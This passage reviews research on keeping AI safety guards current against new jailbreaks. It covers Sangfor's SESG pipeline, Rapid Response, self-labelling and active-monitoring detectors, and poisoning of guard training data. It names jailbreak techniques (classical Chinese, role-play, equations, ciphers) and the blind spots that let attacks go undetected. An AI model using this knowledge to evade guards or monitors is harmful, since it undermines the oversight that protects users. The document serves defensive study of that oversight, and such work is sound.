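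The rewritten requests keep their original labels, so the generators don't need to recognise the disguise. The check in the second step could still discard some of these requests, and the three generators may also have the same blind spots.

### Sangfor's results

Between April and June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats. Ming and colleagues say each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process. The 16 to 24 hours include confirming the threat, but not the time before anyone noticed it.

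They studied six of the threats in detail: three new techniques and three new harmful topics. The table shows F1 on each threat for the original guard and for the versions immediately before and after SESG trained on that threat.

| Threat | Original guard | Just before training on it | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
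| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests written as equations | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training on earlier threats raised the guard's scores on later ones by only 3 to 11 points, while training on a threat itself added 11 to 74. This is fairly direct evidence that a guard can fail on a threat because its training data left it out. The new training did little damage elsewhere, since the final guard scored about the same as the original or slightly higher on six general safety benchmarks.

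Ming and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger base models. Before training on the new threats, a Qwen guard with 8 billion parameters did better than the original 1.7-billion-parameter guard on all three techniques (it scored 88.5 on classical Chinese, for example) but slightly worse on all three new topics. The larger model may have recognised familiar harms in unfamiliar forms from pretraining, but it had no information that Sangfor wanted gambling advice blocked. The topic scores are therefore weak evidence about inherited blind spots. Many developers elsewhere would never ask a guard to flag some of this content, such as a question about hot pot that counts as a false territorial claim because it calls Chongqing a South Korean city.

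The original guard already caught 97.4% of the role-play attacks, but it also flagged 66.9% of the harmless role-plays. Training lowered that false-positive rate to 1.7%, so SESG mostly fixed over-blocking in this case. The 97.4% is hard to reconcile with the test set, whose harmful cases are supposed to be ones the guard had let through.

All these figures come from the developer, and most of them from its own customers' traffic. As an outside check, Ming and colleagues tested the guard on versions of three published attacks, one for each technique. The final guard's F1 scores were 94.0 on classical Chinese, 97.1 on role-play and 92.4 on equations. These test sets contain no harmless items, so they can't detect over-blocking, and precision is always 100%, which makes F1 higher than recall. The scores correspond to miss rates of about 11%, 6% and 14%, a large improvement on the original guard's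 40%, 30% and 44%. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had no training from SESG, scored nearly as well on role-play and equations.

SESG failed to close only one threat, an attack in a language with little training text. The generators wrote poor examples in that language, and the security team took over after two failed rounds. The case is especially relevant to inherited blind spots because the generators' weakness kept the attack out of the guard's training, even though people had already found and described it.

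Ming and colleagues tested SESG's third step, which selects examples by difficulty, on gambling and role-play. Training on only the hard examples gave F1 scores of 90.1 on gambling and 89.4 on role-play, compared with 97.3 and 98.5 for all 4,000 examples. SESG's selection gave 98.6 and 98.4 while using between about a third and almost half less data. The main benefit is therefore smaller training sets, which matters because SESG retrains on everything it has kept.

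Hard examples alone aren't enough because they are unevenly split between harmful and harmless. Ming and colleagues' counts imply that about 1,520 of the 2,000 harmful gambling examples were hard for the earlier guard, compared with 560 of the 2,000 harmless ones. A guard trained on only these would get nearly three harmful examples for each harmless one. SESG adds easy examples of both kinds, at a higher rate for the kind that the guard already handles better. Reversing the rates lowered F1 to 94.0 on gambling and 97.3 on role-play.

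The reinforcement learning stage raised F1 on role-play from 93.5 to 98.4. But on requests written as equations, which the guard hadn't trained on yet, F1 fell from 73.2 to 68.7. In the other round that used this stage, the score on one untrained threat rose by about two points, so the drop may not be typical. The drop is still a reason to test each new version on attacks the developer has kept out of training.

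No ablation compares real examples with a written description alone, or three generators with one, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from observing attacks and how much from writing thousands of examples about a known problem.

### Rapid response

Defenders may not be able to wait for thirty examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a guard could learn a technique from a single successful attack. They gave the attack to a Llama model, which summarised the strategy and then wrote similar attacks for other harmful requests. After 1,000 attempts per technique, they fine-tuned a Llama guard on the results together with ordinary queries, and set its threshold to keep its refusal rate unchanged.

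The experiment used six published jailbreak methods in place of attacks from real users. Given one example of each method, the fine-tuned guard reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same methods by 99.6%. It reduced the success rate of attacks using an unseen variant of each method by 93.6%. For example, a guard trained on requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes was tested on requests in Morse code.

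When the researchers trained the guard on repeated copies of the original examples, the average attack success rate across both tests was 12%. When they trained it on the 1,000 generated attacks per technique, the rate was about 1.3%. A more capable generator also helped, though not consistently. Another method, in which a model wrote text patterns for a filter to match, did well against the original attacks but much worse against the variants.

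The variants were still very similar to attacks that the guard had trained on. The experiment shows how quickly a developer can fix a known weakness and block some similar attacks, but it can't show how the guard would handle a seventh method. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the response works might design attacks that exploit it.

Rapid response depends on someone recognising a jailbreak after it succeeds. In the experiment, another Llama model did this. If the monitoring model misses the same attacks as the guard, the response to those attacks never starts.

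### Attacks that nobody detects

Piet and colleagues measured this problem with a detector first trained on one month of human-labelled data. Each week, the detector labelled the new prompts itself, and they retrained it on those labels. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts, the same as a detector retrained on human labels. Without retraining, it caught 95.8%.

This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. The detector could recognise slightly altered attacks, learn from them and recognise the next alterations. But the data may exaggerate how gradual the change was. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks were simulated uses of 76 prompts, which the researchers sampled according to votes on a website. As a result, the data for many weeks repeated prompts that the detector had already learned.

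Self-labelling did worse when the detector started with less human-labelled data. With only one week of that data, the detector caught 98.0% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate without any retraining. Retraining on its own labels lowered this slightly to 97.5%, apparently because the detector learned from its own labelling errors. Retraining on human labels raised it to 99.8%.

The researchers then tested two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the data. Among the attacks that got harmful answers, the detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. If a developer had relied on the detector to collect training examples, most of these attacks would have entered the data labelled as harmless.

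Piet and colleagues' alternative, active monitoring, classifies prompts by their effects. It selects prompts that led to a harmful answer and uses a model to separate the harmful request from the text around it. It then puts ten other harmful requests into the same text, and classifies that text as a jailbreak if the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm. This method caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks of the two unfamiliar kinds.

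The detection rate affects how long attackers can use a new technique. If a developer needs 30 examples and detects 10% of successful attacks, about 300 attacks will succeed before the developer has enough. At a detection rate of 51%, about 59 will succeed.

Active monitoring has its own blind spot because another classifier must first recognise that an answer is harmful. Piet and colleagues used a separate moderation model for this, since their own detector would have kept missing the same attacks. But a disguised answer could get past both. The method also works only for jailbreaks that a user can reuse with other requests.

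*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes another way to look for missed attacks. A stronger model judges real conversations without access to the guard's decisions, and reviewers check the cases where the two models disagree. They also check a sample of the cases where the models agree, because some of these may be attacks that both missed. The sample might have to be very large to include a rare type of attack.

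Outside reports, such as customer reports of harmful answers and jailbreaks published on forums, can fill some of these gaps. But an attacker who wants to keep using a jailbreak has good reason not to share it. Peng and colleagues note that monitoring works best when most people who discover jailbreaks are harmless and use the same techniques as the dangerous ones.

### Harm, privacy and planted data

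A developer can't learn from an attack until someone has tried it. If each successful attack does little damage, the developer may be able to fix the problem before much harm accumulates. But Peng and colleagues say that rapid response alone may be inadequate where one harmful answer could cause substantial damage. For example, an attacker who gets an answer about a biological weapon still has it after the developer retrains the guard.

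Severe domains also produce few attacks to learn from. One partial remedy is to collect jailbreaks that people use for milder purposes, such as getting a model to swear, and rewrite them for the severe domain. Both SESG and rapid response can do this, because they separate the technique from the request. This remedy won't help with disguises that depend on the subject, such as a code name for a particular chemical.

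Privacy limits what developers can collect and what outsiders can check. Markov and colleagues masked personal information before using production data, and they couldn't share their production test set for privacy and legal reasons. Outsiders who can't see which attacks a developer collected can't tell whether a later failure came from a gap in that collection.

Finally, attackers can plant data for the developer to collect. Someone could submit many harmless messages in an unusual style, hoping that the guard will learn to block everyone who writes that way. Thirty similar messages might be enough to form a cluster in SESG, but a person would still have to mistake it for a real threat. Ming and colleagues keep that human check partly to make such poisoning difficult. *Persona Guardrail* limits how many examples can come from one source. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), in contrast, describes a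 guard that searches for new jailbreak datasets every week or month and adds the popular ones to its reference collection without human review. This saves work, but an attacker who can make a dataset popular might be able to choose what the guard learns.
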